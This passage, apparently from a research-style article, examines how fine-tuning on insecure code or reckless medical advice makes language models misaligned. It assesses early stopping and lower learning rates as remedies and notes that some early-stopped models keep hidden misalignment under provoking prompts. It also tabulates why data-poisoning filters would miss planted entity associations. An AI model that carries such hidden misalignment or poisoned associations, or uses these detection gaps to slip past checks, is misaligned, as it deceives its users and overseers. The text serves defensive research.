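Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, seven runs led to misalignment. For each of these runs, the researchers looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code copy. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run got that far after 8 of 40 training steps. In two other runs, that version had learned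 only 75% and 87% of the task.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant, and because the researchers chose the stopping points using the same sentence openings they used to judge success. The figures also fit poorly with Betley and colleagues' finding that coding kept improving as misalignment rose.

Early stopping failed when the model learned the side effect together with the task. In 13 of the insecure-code runs, the models became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Stopping early avoided this in 11 of them. In the other two, accuracy had already dropped when one model had learned 5.9% of the coding task and the other 0%. Early stopping worked in the other run of each of these models, so a developer can't rely on a stopping point from an earlier run.

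It did worse on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none could reach 90% without misalignment. The sentence openings cover harm and human safety, so they partly measure the behaviour that the medical data teaches. The result may therefore be due more to the test's closeness to the training subject than to medical data in general.

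A model can also retain hidden misalignment when its training is stopped early. Under prompts designed to provoke misalignment, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved like the copy trained on secure code.

Companies that fine-tune models through a commercial interface often can't save intermediate versions, but they may be able to lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better.

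It is unclear whether either remedy would stop a planted entity association. Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before the association, but some associations form very quickly. In the experiments with "vermilion", surprising words were already leaking after three insertions.

### What the developer has to know

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | With ten poisoned poems about Guatemala |
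|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | None about the association | One word barely changes the score |
| Language-model judge | What kind of content is suspicious | Each poem looks normal |
| Influence estimates | An output that shows the problem | Useful once someone has noticed the country |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the behaviour and of any trigger | The prompt would probably have to mention the country |
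| Stratified inoculation | The same, plus examples certain to lack the behaviour | The developer would also need clean poems |
| Early stopping | A test that detects the behaviour | The test would have to include poems and count the right word |
| Lower learning rate | None to apply it, but a test to confirm that it worked | It may also weaken the learning of the task |

Developers can take general precautions even without a specific suspicion. Computing the loss on prompts as well as responses more than halved the average attack success rate in PoisonForge, and rewriting surprising passages reduced the leakage of new facts. Adding clean examples of every task may also help, but these examples can strengthen a link to a name, so developers would need to test names as well as tasks.
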